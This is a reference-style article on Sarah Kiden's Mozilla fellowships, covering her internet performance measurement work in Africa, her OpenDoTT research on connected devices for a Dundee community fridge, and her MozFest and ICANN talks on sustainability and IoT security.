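# Sarah Kiden's Mozilla fellowships: internet measurement, trusted connected devices and AI in Africa

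## The first fellowship, 2017–2018: measuring the internet in Africa

Sarah Kiden is a Ugandan technologist and design researcher who has held two fellowships connected with Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla and the Ford Foundation, a US philanthropy, funded the first, from 2017 to 2018, which Kiden spent measuring internet performance at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy research organisation in Cape Town. The second, from 2019 to 2022, was a doctoral fellowship on trustworthy connected devices, which the European Union funded and Mozilla ran with the University of Dundee and then Northumbria University.

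Kiden worked in university computing before the first fellowship. She earned a degree in information technology at Uganda Christian University and a master's in information systems at Uganda Martyrs University, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Kiden Sarah (Ms), Christian University, Uganda*. She then worked at Uganda Christian University as web and e-learning administrator, helped write its technology policy, and rose to head its systems team. She also trained engineers for Uganda's research and education network in campus network design, monitoring and security, according to ICANNWiki's *Sarah Kiden*.

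Alongside this she volunteered in internet governance with the Internet Society and with ICANN, the body that coordinates the world's domain names. She has sat on ICANN's At-Large committee, which represents ordinary internet users. Her *At-Large Statement of Interest (SOI) Form* also lists two terms in the secretariat of At-Large's African regional organisation, from 2016 to 2020, a period that includes the whole fellowship.

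### How the Ford-Mozilla scheme worked

Ford and Mozilla launched the Open Web Fellows programme in 2015. They believed that advocacy groups and governments lacked people who understood the technology, and that they could not match what private companies paid. The programme therefore placed technologists inside established organisations for ten months, according to Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, a review of the first year. The host supplied colleagues and knowledge of the field, and the fellow supplied technical skill. Neither Mozilla nor the host employed the fellows, who received $60,000 in ten monthly instalments, plus supplements for costs such as childcare and health insurance. In return they had to "work open", which meant reporting progress early and putting code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

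Mozilla (2017) picked 11 fellows from more than 300 applicants for its third cohort. Kiden went to Research ICT Africa, and others went to Human Rights Watch, Citizen Lab and the Brooklyn Public Library. In a companion announcement, Mozilla (2017) said the fellows' projects would draw attention to "internet health", along with privacy, security and net neutrality.

Internet health is Mozilla's framework for judging the state of the internet. Mozilla's *Internet Health Report 2018* (2018) divides it into five issues, each with a question: privacy and security (how safe is the internet?), openness (is it open?), digital inclusion (who is welcome online?), web literacy (who can succeed there?) and decentralisation (who has control?). The report gives no overall score. It lists access, affordability and encryption as improving and censorship, harassment and energy use as worsening, and it warns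 that simple indicators leave out a lot. The credits of Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* name Kiden among many contributors. Kiden (2020) used the framework again in *Co-designing IoT with Communities*, putting the same five questions to an audience interested in connected devices.

### The brief in Cape Town

Research ICT Africa was the only African host organisation that year. It advertised for someone to work on broadband performance, internet peering and user behaviour (*Mozilla press release*, 2017). The fellow could improve MySpeedTest, an open-source phone app from Georgia Tech that the organisation had long used to collect performance data, or gather and analyse measurements with another tool. The team was heavily male, and the organisation said it would particularly welcome a female fellow.

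The advertisement also raised the concern that apps that record how a connection performs can record what the user does with it. Research ICT Africa said it anonymised its data and used them only for academic purposes, but it wanted the fellow to help think through privacy, surveillance and tracking as the work went on.

The timing suited the project because on 1 June 2017 the organisation signed an agreement with AFRINIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Africa, to do joint research on broadband performance, cyber security and other subjects. Research ICT Africa's *Bridging policy and technical research on internet measurements in Africa* (2017) presents the agreement as a way to bring together network engineers and policy researchers who had worked separately. Kiden had experience in both fields, as a systems engineer who had spent several years in internet governance.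 She set up a GitHub repository for the project, named africa-internet-measurements, which ICANNWiki links to.

### Why distance slows a page down

Four technical terms recur in the work. *Throughput* is the amount of data a connection actually delivers each second, roughly what people mean by internet speed. *Latency* is the time a small packet of data takes to reach a server and come back, measured in thousandths of a second (milliseconds, or ms). *Peering* is an arrangement by which two networks exchange traffic directly, often at a shared facility called an internet exchange point, instead of paying a third network to carry it. *Content hosting* refers to where a website's files are stored and which company stores them.

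A faster line does not cure high latency, and a small calculation shows why. To open a page, a browser contacts the server, agrees on encryption, asks for the page, and then asks for the images and scripts that the page needs. Many of these steps must wait for the reply to the one before. As a rough guide:

load time ≈ (number of round trips × latency) + (page size ÷ throughput)

For example, a page of one megabyte (eight megabits) takes 0.8 seconds to transfer over a line of 10 megabits per second. Suppose loading it also requires ten round trips. If the server is in the reader's own country and the latency is 50 ms, these add 0.5 seconds, for a total of 1.3 seconds. If the server is overseas and the latency is 200 ms, they add 2 seconds, for a total of 2.8. Doubling the speed of the line would save 0.4 seconds in either case, while moving the page from the overseas server to the local one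 would save 1.5.

The page and the line are invented, and real browsers overlap some of the steps, but the latencies are realistic. In *Internet development in Africa*, Calandro, Chavula and Phokeer found a median latency of about 50 ms for African news sites hosted in the reader's country and medians between 100 and 300 ms for those hosted elsewhere. High latency also stops a connection from reaching the full speed of the line. According to Cloudflare's *African traffic growth and predictions for the future*, performance worsens drastically once latency reaches about 80 ms.

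### Results at the Africa Internet Summit

Kiden's work was presented at the Africa Internet Summit in Dakar in May 2018. The agenda for a training day on 6 May, the *AIS'18 Internet Measurements Workshop* (2018), lists "Sarah" of Research ICT Africa as speaking on broadband performance in Uganda. On 8 May, Research ICT Africa gave a broader presentation, *Internet performance in Africa* (2018), on throughput, latency and content hosting. The organisation's page for it names no presenter, but AFRINIC's *Study challenges policy makers to make Africa's content local* reports on a summit panel about the same three subjects. It credits the underlying study jointly to Josiah Chavula, Enrico Calandro, Martin Levy of the internet company Cloudflare, and Kiden, whose surname it misspells as "Kinden". Chavula gave the talk and Kiden sat on the panel.

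The study found that networks in Europe or North America were sometimes quicker to reach from an African country than networks elsewhere in Africa. It also found "latency clusters", groups of countries with fast links among themselves. The team urged governments to encourage investment in data centres and local exchange points. Researchers in the region shared some of these views. In the slides for *Dissecting the African Internet*, Phokeer also sorts African networks into clusters and attributes the western cluster's long delays to its heavier use of international carriers.

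The detailed numbers come from a related study by Calandro and colleagues, which Kiden did not co-author. They compiled a list of about 1,100 local news websites across Africa, reasoning that people in a country both produce and read local news. Over five days, they ran traceroute from measurement devices in African countries to those sites. Traceroute lists each machine a packet passes through and the delay at each step. They collected 19,299 successful measurements and used a commercial database to match each server's address to a country.

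About 85% of the sites were hosted outside the country they served, and American companies hosted about 58% of the whole sample. South Africa had the highest share of local hosting, at 46%. These figures are a better guide to who hosts African news than to how far it travels. Cloudflare alone hosted 22% of the sites, and its content delivery network keeps copies of a site on servers in many places. A South African reader may well load a page from an "American-hosted" site from a server in Johannesburg, which explains why the median delays in South Africa were almost the same for local sites (22 ms) and remote ones (25 ms).

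Hosting a website in its home country can even make it slower. In Ghana the median delay was 205 ms for local sites and 127 ms for foreign ones, and in Morocco it was 152 ms and 68 ms. The paper attributes this to a lack of peering, meaning direct connections between networks. Without peering, traffic between two networks in the same country has to leave the country and return. In one test from inside Ghana, traffic to the Ghanaian government's website went through South Africa, the United Kingdom and South Africa again, and took 380 ms. The worked example's lesson that closer sites are faster therefore holds only where local networks peer.

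*The impact of remote hosting on Internet performance* (2018), a CPRsouth policy brief by the same authors, drew on this work to recommend that governments support incentives for data centres, cheaper local hosting, wider use of content delivery networks, and regulation that encourages internet providers to peer at local exchanges. It is less clear how much these measures would help people who are offline. Research ICT Africa's 2017 household surveys in seven countries, which the study also used, found that the cost of data was the main obstacle to internet use. Many respondents cited slow speed in some countries (36.5% in Mozambique, 24% in South Africa), but hardly any did in Rwanda. Hosting affects the cost of data because providers pay for the international capacity used to fetch pages from abroad and pass the expense on to customers, but the study did not estimate how much a customer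 would save.

### Why there was so little to go on

A survey that AFRINIC ran in early 2019, shortly after the fellowship, shows how little evidence there was in those years. *State of Internet Measurement in Africa*, by Isah, Phokeer and colleagues, reports 123 complete responses, most of them from internet providers and academic networks. Only 31 respondents, or 25%, had ever run a measurement campaign. That figure probably understates how much measurement they did, because many respondents took "campaign" to mean a long exercise with special equipment, and 55% said they collected data on the metrics that mattered to them. However, people who answer a survey about measurement are more likely than most to do some.

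The survey attributes the scarcity to too few measurement platforms, little awareness of the subject and a lack of skills. The most widely deployed hardware platform, RIPE Atlas, relies on small devices that volunteers plug into their networks. In May 2019 it had 231 active devices in Africa, covering 7.3% of the networks to which AFRINIC had issued numbers. M-Lab, a consortium that publishes open performance data, had more than 500 servers worldwide in 2018, but the survey found seven live ones in Africa.

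The tools people used were also poorly suited to what they wanted to measure. Throughput was the most popular metric, chosen by 111 respondents, but RIPE Atlas does not measure it. The free program perfSONAR does, but only ten respondents used it. The training day in Dakar where Kiden was due to speak covered both tools. The largest gap was in mobile performance, which few studies or platforms covered even though most Africans who go online do so by phone. Apps such as MySpeedTest were meant to measure it.

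### What measurement does for policy and rights

Before Kiden arrived, Research ICT Africa had argued in *Measuring broadband performance in South Africa* that performance data let customers check what they are paying for and help regulators decide on policy and investment. It had added in *AFRINIC/RIA workshop on internet measurement initiatives in Africa* that regulators can use such data to see whether an intervention worked.

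There is little sign that internet measurement has shaped policy. AFRINIC's *Cyber policy*, an account of a 2017 panel on measurement and digital rights that included Research ICT Africa, says the literature contains very few cases in which measurement helped to form internet policy. The link between measurement and rights is weaker still. In a talk that AFRINIC summarised, Calandro wanted measurement to cover users' digital rights, including their liberties, as well as the state of the network. The most direct example is detecting censorship. One Nigerian collaborator on such work answered the 2019 survey, but few respondents gave censorship as a reason for measuring. Kiden's project dealt with speed, delay and hosting, which affect whether people can use the internet at a tolerable cost and quality. Nothing published about it describes work on censorship or shutdowns.

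Research ICT Africa has since moved towards measuring mobile connections. Its *Internet performance measurement* describes a planned study, led by Nawal Omar, that would run comparable mobile speed tests in eight countries alongside the organisation's 2022 household survey. The tests would record locations so that researchers could compare regions within a country. Its publications also include a November 2022 policy brief on South Africa's internet performance. The dependence on foreign infrastructure that the Dakar panel discussed continued after the fellowship. In 2025, Wurah, Anya and Benson reported in *A Call to Arms* that African traffic still passed through Europe and that the continent still relied on services abroad for basic functions such as looking up domain names. They proposed a measurement observatory for Africa.

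## The second fellowship, 2019–2022: connected technology for community groups

Kiden's first fellowship dealt with how quickly the internet carried data in Africa and where websites were stored. In her second, from 2019 to 2022, she studied what the Internet of Things (IoT) might do for community groups. The IoT consists of everyday objects that contain sensors or computers and connect to the internet, such as smart speakers, doorbells and health monitors. Kiden was one of five doctoral researchers on a programme called Open Design of Trusted Things (OpenDoTT).

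### How OpenDoTT worked

The programme began from a concern about trust in connected devices, which can collect data about the people around them and pass it on in ways those people do not understand. CORDIS's *Open Design of Trusted Things*, the European Commission's published report on the project, attributes this to companies developing products around what is technically possible and business models that depend on capturing data, while lawmakers have to catch up. Product designers also had too little contact with people campaigning for a healthier internet. OpenDoTT therefore trained a handful of researchers in both fields and in electronics.

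The EU funded the doctoral programme with €1.5 million from its Horizon 2020 research budget (Hill, 2018, *University and Mozilla announce doctoral programme for ‘Healthier IoT’*), or about €300,000 for each of the five places. The money came through the Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme, which trains researchers. The degree was an "industrial doctorate", in which a university shares the training with an organisation outside academia, in this case Mozilla.

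Smaller partners taught specific skills. Officine Innesto, an Italian company with roots in the Arduino circuit board community, taught open hardware, whose designs anyone may inspect, copy and change. The design firms STBY and Quicksand taught field research, and Simply Secure (now Superbloom) taught usable security. Under the launch plan, the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin was to teach internet policy, but according to CORDIS, Mozilla taught it instead.

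In the first year, the researchers learned design research and developed early concepts with the people they were studying. In the second, they worked on open hardware and built prototypes with Mozilla's internet health principles in mind. Lockdown disrupted the hardware training, so Officine Innesto made custom kits. In the third year, the researchers turned to policy and advocacy and criticised their prototypes from a legal point of view.

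The researchers were supposed to spend the first year in Dundee and then 18 months together at Mozilla in Berlin, according to Fonseca, who held the post on smart cities. Fonseca notes in *Posts with Tag* that the academic side moved from Dundee to Northumbria University, in Newcastle, in June 2020. Jon Rogers, the design professor who had coordinated the project at Dundee, also moved there.

OpenDoTT's *Team* page lists Kiden under "Communities and Neighbourhoods". The other posts covered wearable devices, smart homes, smart cities and a trust mark (a label to show buyers which devices deserve confidence). Kiden's subject raised the difficulty that people who share an object in a public place may have had no say in what it records, whereas someone who buys a smart speaker for their home has at least chosen it.

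### The Dundee West End Community Fridge

Kiden chose as her case a community fridge, a shared public fridge where people leave and take surplus food free of charge. The one in Dundee's West End had been running since July 2019, the month OpenDoTT's first researchers were due to start. The Gate Church, through its Carbon Saving Project, set it up on Perth Road with a grant from the Scottish Government's Climate Challenge Fund. The Courier, a Dundee newspaper, likened it to a food bank, except that nobody needed a referral and refrigeration allowed a wider choice than tins and packets. The fridge was therefore meant from the start both to help the climate and to feed people who were struggling financially.

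Kiden (2021) reports in *OpenDoTT Current IoT Practices Dataset* that for the first-year study she interviewed 26 people in person, on Zoom or by phone, 18 of them in the UK. The interviews were semi-structured, so she prepared questions but let the conversation wander from them. She also volunteered at the fridge, and observed and shadowed its staff and volunteers to see how it ran. The pandemic cut some of this work short.

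Kiden had prepared probes, a design research tool consisting of small kits that people take away and use to record their own lives, often with a diary, a camera or postcards. Because of pandemic restrictions, she never used them. This probably harmed the study more than it would have harmed most, because someone who takes food from a public fridge and does not want to discuss it with a researcher might still fill in a postcard at home.

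The recruitment methods add to that concern. Kiden found interviewees through a sign-up form, direct approaches, posts on Twitter and LinkedIn, and recommendations, including those from earlier participants (snowball sampling). All of these reach organisers and volunteers more easily than people who come for food and leave. She doesn't say how many of the 26 were in each group.

For context, Kiden also interviewed five organisations with no connection to Dundee, which she named in her slides for an ICANN webinar in December 2020. Two were in London: Hubbub, which runs a network of community fridges, and the People's Fridge in Brixton. The others were Kijiji Yeetu in Nairobi, the Zuri Foundation in South Africa's northern Limpopo province, and UnshelteredTV in Chico, California.

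The two African groups could have been the most useful part of the comparison. Kiden listed contrasting IoT deployments among her research interests, and one of her slides was headed "One size does not fit all". A device that suits a church project in Scotland may be useless where electricity is unreliable or data are expensive, and her first fellowship had given her reason to know this. But only eight interviewees were outside the UK. Even if all eight belonged to the three groups abroad, that averages fewer than three people per group, and the slides do not describe what any of the groups did or how their needs differed from Dundee's.

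Kiden's slides also list the themes that were emerging from the interviews:

- ubuntu, which she glosses as a sense of belonging
- community building
- social inclusion and exclusion, and "the unseen"
- ecological stewardship
- low and high technology
- health
- leadership, partnerships, funding and support
- efficiency, with room for growth
- privacy and security

Ubuntu is an idea from southern Africa, often summed up as "a person is a person through other people". Kiden does not tie any theme to a particular group, so this one may have come from the interviews in Limpopo or Nairobi, or she may have used the word for something she saw among volunteers in Dundee. Little of what she heard was about devices. Two of the nine themes (low and high technology, and privacy and security) plainly concern technology, and efficiency may do so in part. The rest are about people, food and money.

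Northumbria's online repository holds the study's material, including interview transcripts and notes, photographs, recruitment documents and the unused probes. Other researchers can therefore read what the interviewees said, which is unusual for a project of this size and partly makes up for how brief the published themes are.

### A prototype and a five-day visit

In the second year, Kiden returned to the same fridge for continuity. *OpenDoTT Deployment Dataset* (Kiden, 2022) describes a study built around a prototype and a field visit. She supplemented these with storyboards, sequences of drawings that show someone using a product, and with Miro, an online whiteboard that several people can use at once. Seven people, all in the UK, took part through interviews and workshops, and two of the sessions were virtual. Online recruitment had found few participants, so she organised a five-day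 visit to meet people in person.

Kiden does not explain in the dataset's description what the prototype did. It probably used open hardware, since OpenDoTT set aside the second year for that and her 2020 slides gave it as her next step. She also does not mention any period of daily use at the fridge, although the dataset's title contains the word "deployment". A five-day visit is long enough to find out whether volunteers understand an idea and like it, but not whether anyone would still be looking after the device six months later.

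A sample of seven is small, but small samples are common in this kind of research, which aims for detail about a few people. Namrata Primlani, the OpenDoTT researcher who worked on the trust mark, drew on interviews and design sessions with nine participants for one part of a doctoral thesis, *A new framework for trust in the Internet of Things* (Primlani, 2024). Kiden's sample is too small to support a general claim about community fridges, let alone community groups in Africa, and her evidence comes mainly from a single fridge in a Scottish city.

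The second dataset, which Kiden deposited in the same repository in December 2022, contains field notes, storyboards and photographs of the prototypes. Its description lists no interview transcripts.

### Priorities before devices

Kiden published her main argument from this work in a conference paper, *Before the Tech Bit* (2023), with Angelika Strohmayer and Joyce Yee, who supervised the project at Northumbria. *Before the Tech Bit* combines research on communities that build their own technology, including telecommunications networks, with research on using technology to share food and reduce waste. As its title suggests, there is much to learn about a community fridge before introducing technology. Kiden, Strohmayer and Yee conclude that digital projects must take a community's priorities seriously, and that any technology should be locally relevant and respond to something a grassroots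 organisation really wants.

Her slides include the Prayer Companion, an example of what "locally relevant" can mean. Designers at Goldsmiths, University of London, made this small device for a community of nuns. It displays a stream of news and other messages from the internet to suggest subjects for prayer. Few other people would want one, but it works because it fits the nuns' existing habit of daily prayer.

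In this general form, the argument is hard to disagree with, because hardly anyone proposes to ignore what a community wants. It matters only if it can lead a designer to build nothing, and OpenDoTT's timetable made that difficult. The programme had set aside the second year for hardware prototypes before any researcher had met a community, so Kiden would still have had to make one even if the people at the fridge had told her they needed a van.

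It can also be reasonable to introduce some technology early. People rarely ask for a device they have never heard of, and asking about their priorities may produce only familiar answers. A storyboard or rough prototype gives them something to react to, or reject. CORDIS describes Kiden's contribution in similar terms, saying that she advocated for communities to be able to make more informed decisions about the implications of IoT design. Showing a prototype early does not contradict *Before the Tech Bit*, as long as the designer is willing to abandon it.

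By the end of the fellowship, the Dundee fridge's greatest need was money. Transition Dundee, the social enterprise that ran it by that time, was applying for local climate funding in November 2022 with a bid titled *Reducing food waste in Dundee*, posted by "lynsey" (2022). By then the fridge had saved more than 220 tonnes of food. When the total reached 250 tonnes, The Courier reported that the Scottish Government had rejected the project's latest bid and that the fridge would close without urgent help. Its co-founder, Lynsey Penny, was trying to raise £30,000 from the public to run it for a year.

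The fridge gave away food cheaply, at roughly 36 pence a kilogram, based on the newspaper's figure of 250 tonnes over three years, or about 83 tonnes a year. Penny blamed the shortage on grant funders who were "heavily oversubscribed" after years of cuts and a rise in the cost of living. A later profile in The Courier described how she had turned to the community when the fridge was at risk of closing. Funding had been on Kiden's list of themes since 2020.

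### What a sensor or camera would add

The argument of *Before the Tech Bit* is easier to judge with specific devices in mind. The devices discussed here are hypothetical or come from other projects, and there is no sign that Kiden proposed any of them for Dundee.

The easiest device to defend is a thermometer that messages volunteers when the fridge gets too warm. The project handled 83 tonnes of food a year, or about 230 kilograms a day, so a fault that nobody noticed overnight could spoil a lot of food and might make someone ill. The thermometer needs no information about visitors. Its main drawback is that someone has to answer the messages and replace the battery.

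The usefulness of a device that counts visits is more doubtful. *Following The Food*, a project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, sought to collect enough useful data about Worcester's community fridges while keeping them self-service. Its designers combined a monitoring device with volunteers' observations and surveys in which people reported the fridge's condition. The combination makes sense because a door sensor, for example, cannot distinguish between someone leaving food, taking food, or looking in and finding nothing.

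Researchers in the Netherlands went further and placed a "community smart fridge" beside a community centre for a total of 30 days in summer and winter. *What is the impact of a community smart fridge?* explains that the fridge tracked reductions in food waste in real time, while the researchers used a survey to ask about food insecurity. Such figures could help organisers make their case to funders. However, the Dundee project lost the grant even though it could already report its tonnage, and more precise data will not help if funders have run out of money.

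There is also some doubt about whom the figures serve. Fridge networks often convert the weight of food into "meals equivalent", a measure that Oliver questions in *Scarcity within Abundance*. In its bid, Transition Dundee equated its 220 tonnes of food with what seems to be 500,000 meals (the number is missing a digit). That works out at 440 grams a meal, regardless of the type of food. A sensor would make the weight more accurate, but it would not show whether anybody had eaten properly.

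A camera could let people check from home whether the fridge had any food, and let a shop see whether it had room for a donation. But it might also record who came. CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, points out that people can use American community fridges without proving their income, filling in a form or identifying themselves. People did not need a referral to use the Dundee fridge either. Oliver studied two other Scottish fridges, in Portobello and Kirkcaldy, and found that dignity and stigma affect people's everyday access to the food.

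The visitors most likely to stay away from a camera are therefore those who are ashamed to need the food or have reason to fear being identified, such as an insecure immigration status. They may also be the ones who need it most. Kiden's theme of exclusion and "the unseen" applies literally to them, because their absence would be hard to detect. The data would show fewer visits, which a funder could easily read as a fall in demand.

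Designers could reduce the risk by pointing the camera at the shelves and taking a picture only when the door is shut. Visitors would still have to trust that it works this way, because a camera that records faces looks much the same from outside. Primlani's thesis treats trust in connected devices as a matter of visibility, control and consent. A shared fridge does badly on consent, because people who would go without food if they refused have no real choice, even if a notice on the door tells them about the camera.

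Somebody would also have to keep the data. This might be a device company using its own servers, a university for the length of a study, or the fridge's operator. None of these arrangements is stable. The Gate Church's project launched the fridge, but Transition Dundee was running it by 2022, so someone new would have had to take over any recordings within about three years. In her slides, Kiden observed that makers of small local devices are often not security experts and argued that "we should not require them to be". Her point is fair, and it is a good reason to collect as little data as possible.

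Researchers at the University of Dundee had encountered the same problem of upkeep in other neighbourhoods. They had worked with communities over long periods and built things that people valued, but nobody could maintain these things once the funding ended and the researchers left. They turned instead to "infrastructuring", which means creating the conditions for people to design and innovate for themselves. For a fridge whose organisers were struggling to raise £30,000 a year, a device with a subscription or a repair bill would have added another expense. A thermometer alarm might well have been worth the money, but a camera would have been hard to justify.

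### The thesis

According to CORDIS, Kiden and the other four OpenDoTT researchers were still writing their theses when the programme ended in 2022, and had published seven papers between them. Northumbria awarded Primlani's degree in July 2024. Kiden appears to have completed her doctorate too, since the research programme Responsible AI UK titles its profile of her *Dr. Sarah Kiden*. The profile places her at the University of Southampton and describes her doctoral research as a study of how to shape IoT ideas into trustworthy and responsible technologies when working with grassroots communities.

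No public copy of the thesis is easy to find, and neither the profile nor the CORDIS report gives its conclusions. *Before the Tech Bit* is therefore the best available source for what Kiden concluded from the fridge, and the two datasets best show how she reached those conclusions.

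## Presenting the work: MozFest 2021 and other public sessions

While Kiden was studying the fridge in Dundee, she also presented her ideas outside the university. Her largest audience was at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's annual festival on technology and society. OpenDoTT grew out of the festival. According to OpenDoTT's announcement of its plans for 2021, Jon Rogers first worked with Michelle Thorne of Mozilla at MozFest, and they later started the doctoral programme together.

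### How MozFest 2021 worked

The 2021 festival ran from 8 to 19 March and was the first that Mozilla held entirely online. OpenDoTT expected at least 3,000 people and more than 500 sessions. Visitors chose their own ticket price and could return to the sessions online until June. Planning had begun a year earlier, during the first lockdowns. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *5 Federated Design Lessons from MozFest 2021* (2021), the organisers could not predict what people would want, so they ran the festival for two weeks instead of a few days, used several online platforms, scheduled sessions across time zones, and provided recordings.

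Mozilla's staff handle the logistics and set the overall theme, but volunteers called wranglers choose the programme. The Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest 101* explains that past organisers nominate the wranglers, who meet every week for months. The wranglers create the festival's themed areas, known as Spaces, choose and schedule the sessions in each, and help the facilitators who run them. Facilitators apply through an open call. Mozilla calls this sharing of power "federated design".

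Wrangling is a fair amount of unpaid work. In *What you can expect from wrangling at MozFest*, Medien describes wrangling the Openness Space in 2021. The wranglers wrote calls for proposals suited to each Space, judged the submissions and built a schedule, all over Zoom because of the pandemic. Wranglers also have the final say on proposals. MozFest's *Introduction to Wrangling*, a guide for a later festival, puts the number of proposals at 600 to 700. If 2021 drew about as many, the wranglers could have accepted most of them, so they may have shaped the festival as much by how they framed a Space as by whom they turned away.

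### The Sustainability Space

Kiden was one of four wranglers of the Sustainability Space. Mozilla's *Projects/Sustainability/MozFest* lists the others as Cathleen Berger, who led Mozilla's sustainability work; Chris Hartgerink, the head of Liberate Science; and Eriol Fox, a designer at the Open Food Network. The space was the festival's first dedicated sustainability track, although people at the previous MozFest had brainstormed "1000 ideas for a sustainable internet".

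The wranglers took a broad view of the subject. Mozilla described a sustainable future as one "focused on justice and equity for current and future generations", and invited people to explore green technology, supply chains, sustainable making, repair and reuse, smart cities, technology policy or carbon footprints. It did not list food, although two of the four wranglers worked on food projects. Sessions could be debates, art or "virtual fish bowls", in which a few people talk while the others listen.

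The subject was broad enough to include a workshop on infrastructure on 9 March. The Siegel Family Endowment, a US foundation, planned it around its "multidimensional" framework for infrastructure, which asks people in different fields to reconsider how they depend on one another. The foundation's *Event Recap* (2021) places the workshop in the Sustainability Space. Katy Knight, the foundation's executive director, was to present the framework and ask participants where their own work fitted. Alexandra Mateescu of the research institute Data & Society was to speak about care work, domestic labour and digital surveillance, and Jenny Brennan of the Ada Lovelace Institute about the effect of digital technology on the built environment.

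With these two talks, the programme covered more than carbon. Mateescu's subject resembled a problem in Kiden's research, because a care worker in someone else's home, like a visitor to a shared fridge, may have no say over the devices that record them.

Two other sessions dealt with the digital industry's own footprint, though their listings do not name a Space. MozFest's *Firefox Eco-Mode and 1000 More Ideas for a Sustainable Internet* (2021), led by Thorne and a Mozilla fellow from the Data Justice Lab, started from Mozilla's finding that 98% of its greenhouse gas emissions came from people using its products. On that figure, ending all flights and running its offices on clean power would cut Mozilla's emissions by no more than 2%. A small saving in the browser, repeated on every user's machine, could reduce emissions more, although the result would also depend on people's hardware and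 electricity supply, which Mozilla does not control. The facilitators also planned to discuss a policy workshop on trustworthy AI and the climate crisis. In MozFest's *Making sustainability mainstream* (2021), Tom Greenwood and Gauthier Roussilhe asked people to compare how the digital sector treated sustainability in their countries.

Kiden did not lead any of these three sessions. OpenDoTT called her "a leader and curator of the program" of the Space, while Mozilla credits the Space to the four wranglers jointly without saying who chose what. Other OpenDoTT researchers ran sessions. Fonseca organised a discussion of the data needed for a "Universal Registry of Things", which would help people reuse and repair discarded objects. In the AI Wellness Space, Primlani asked participants for stories of creepy encounters with connected products and planned to collect them in a public GitHub repository.

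MozFest's theme that year was trustworthy AI, Mozilla's name for the aim of its AI work. But the published description of the Sustainability Space does not mention AI, so Kiden's role there is evidence of her work on sustainability and community organising, and only weak evidence of work on AI.

### A workshop of her own

Kiden did help to lead a session the following year. MozFest's *A Zine for more Sustainable Food Systems* (2022) lists her with Jaewon Son, a doctoral researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Georgine Obwana. Participants were to work in groups to make a digital zine (a small homemade magazine) about reducing food waste at home or in their neighbourhood, and could keep adding to it for a couple of days afterwards. The Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest Zine Fair March 11 Introducing Our Zine Makers* includes the workshop among the recorded sessions, so it went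 ahead.

The proposal mentions blockchain for tracing food, sensors on farms, drones for surveying land and AI for spotting crop disease. But it focuses on food waste, which it argues is one of the easier climate problems to tackle because people can start by sharing food with their neighbours. Its questions for the groups were first what they could do about waste, and then how technology could support those efforts. Kiden later argued for the same order in *Before the Tech Bit*.

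A zine suited that argument because it lets people record what they already do without having to imagine a device. However, people who choose a MozFest workshop on sustainable food are likely to care about the subject already. The facilitators expected to use the discussion in their research, but they would have learned more from it about what enthusiasts think than about what someone needs from a community fridge.

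### The argument about small devices

On 7 December 2020, three months before MozFest 2021, Kiden made a more technical case at a webinar for ICANN's At-Large community. The webinar was about the IoT and the domain name system (DNS), which turns the names of websites and services into the numerical addresses that computers use. The three speakers had 20 minutes each (ICANN, 2020). Hadia Elminiawi covered end users, Kiden covered communities, and Andrei Kolesnikov, a Russian IoT specialist on ICANN's security and stability committee, covered the technical side. ICANN's *At-Large Capacity Building Webinar* (2020) is a transcript of the French interpretation, so it gives the sense of what they said but not their exact words.

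Kiden's argument began with a forecast on her slides of billions of new devices. *Impact on End Users* (Elminiawi, 2020) gave forecasts of 50 billion connected devices in 2020, 35 billion installed by 2021 and 125 billion by 2030. The first two figures are hard to reconcile, but Kiden's argument depends only on the rough scale. Elminiawi told a questioner that estimates differed because some people counted every chip in a device separately.

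She then discussed who would build the devices. Cheap do-it-yourself electronics had made the IoT accessible to local makers and activists. Many places already had people, some self-taught, who could fix radios, televisions and bicycles, and Kiden wanted to build on their skills. Community networks, which local people set up and run, were also making connections cheaper.

Jabhera Matogoro, listening from Tanzania, doubted that this would reach the countryside. He wrote in the ICANN chat that he lived far from even a 2G signal, and asked how farmers there could use the IoT to monitor their crops. He suspected that the IoT would widen the gap between town and country. Kolesnikov replied that a village could run sensors over low-power radio, with a few local computers instead of a distant cloud service, and said he had just finished such a project in a farming area of Haiti. That solves the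 problem of the missing signal, but someone still has to pay for and maintain the equipment.

Matogoro also asked whether the IoT could strengthen the case for better connectivity in Africa. Kiden thought African countries lacked the right policies but were improving. She gave the example of Uganda, where the regulator had consulted on new licensing rules in about 2018. People without a licence to provide internet services had expressed interest, and it had since become possible to operate as a community network.

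### Who carries the burden of security?

The third step was that newcomers to the IoT should not have to be security experts. On Kiden's slide, this point comes shortly after one about makers and activists, while in the talk she applied it to everyday users, who don't know or care how the DNS works. The difference matters because users can reasonably leave security to whoever made the device, but if the maker is also excused, the work falls to someone else or doesn't get done.

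Kiden answered in the talk that it was "our work" (in translation) to make sure that these devices were secure and caused no trouble for end users. By "our" she presumably meant designers and technical specialists like herself and her audience. That division of labour is reasonable while a project lasts, but people find new flaws in software for years after its release. A doctoral fellowship lasts three years, and the Dundee fridge changed operators within about that time.

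To show what can happen when nobody is responsible, Kolesnikov described a botnet of 400,000 to 600,000 machines. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that attackers use to flood a target with traffic. Much of the harm falls on people other than the devices' owners. The owner of a hijacked camera may not notice, because the camera still takes pictures, and so has little reason to fix it or pay more for a safer one.

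His own advice was mostly for buyers. They should ask whether they need a kettle connected to the cloud, choose their service providers carefully, and distrust little-known devices with no reputable company behind them. This is sensible for someone buying a kettle, but it conflicts with Kiden's hopes for local makers, because a sensor built by a neighbour is also a little-known device. A community group that followed the advice strictly would buy from a large manufacturer. It would also have to do the checking itself, which takes expertise that Kiden did not want to demand.

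Sivasubramanian Muthusamy asked in the chat who owns connected devices and who is accountable for their security. He said that a household owns its refrigerator and a traffic authority owns its traffic lights, but a manufacturer in effect owns part of a phone, and a software company owns the code. The panel did not address the question. Muthusamy later suggested that devices might connect only through a parent network, with people setting the permissions.

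Something like that is probably the best answer for a small group. One gateway between the devices and the internet is easier to maintain than a dozen gadgets, and it can block a sensor from contacting anything except the volunteers' phones. The companies and open-source projects behind the cheap electronics could do even more, because thousands of makers use the same parts. If the standard software updated itself and had no shared default password, makers would get both protections without having to know about them. So Kiden's principle holds up if someone upstream takes on the work and has the money to continue.

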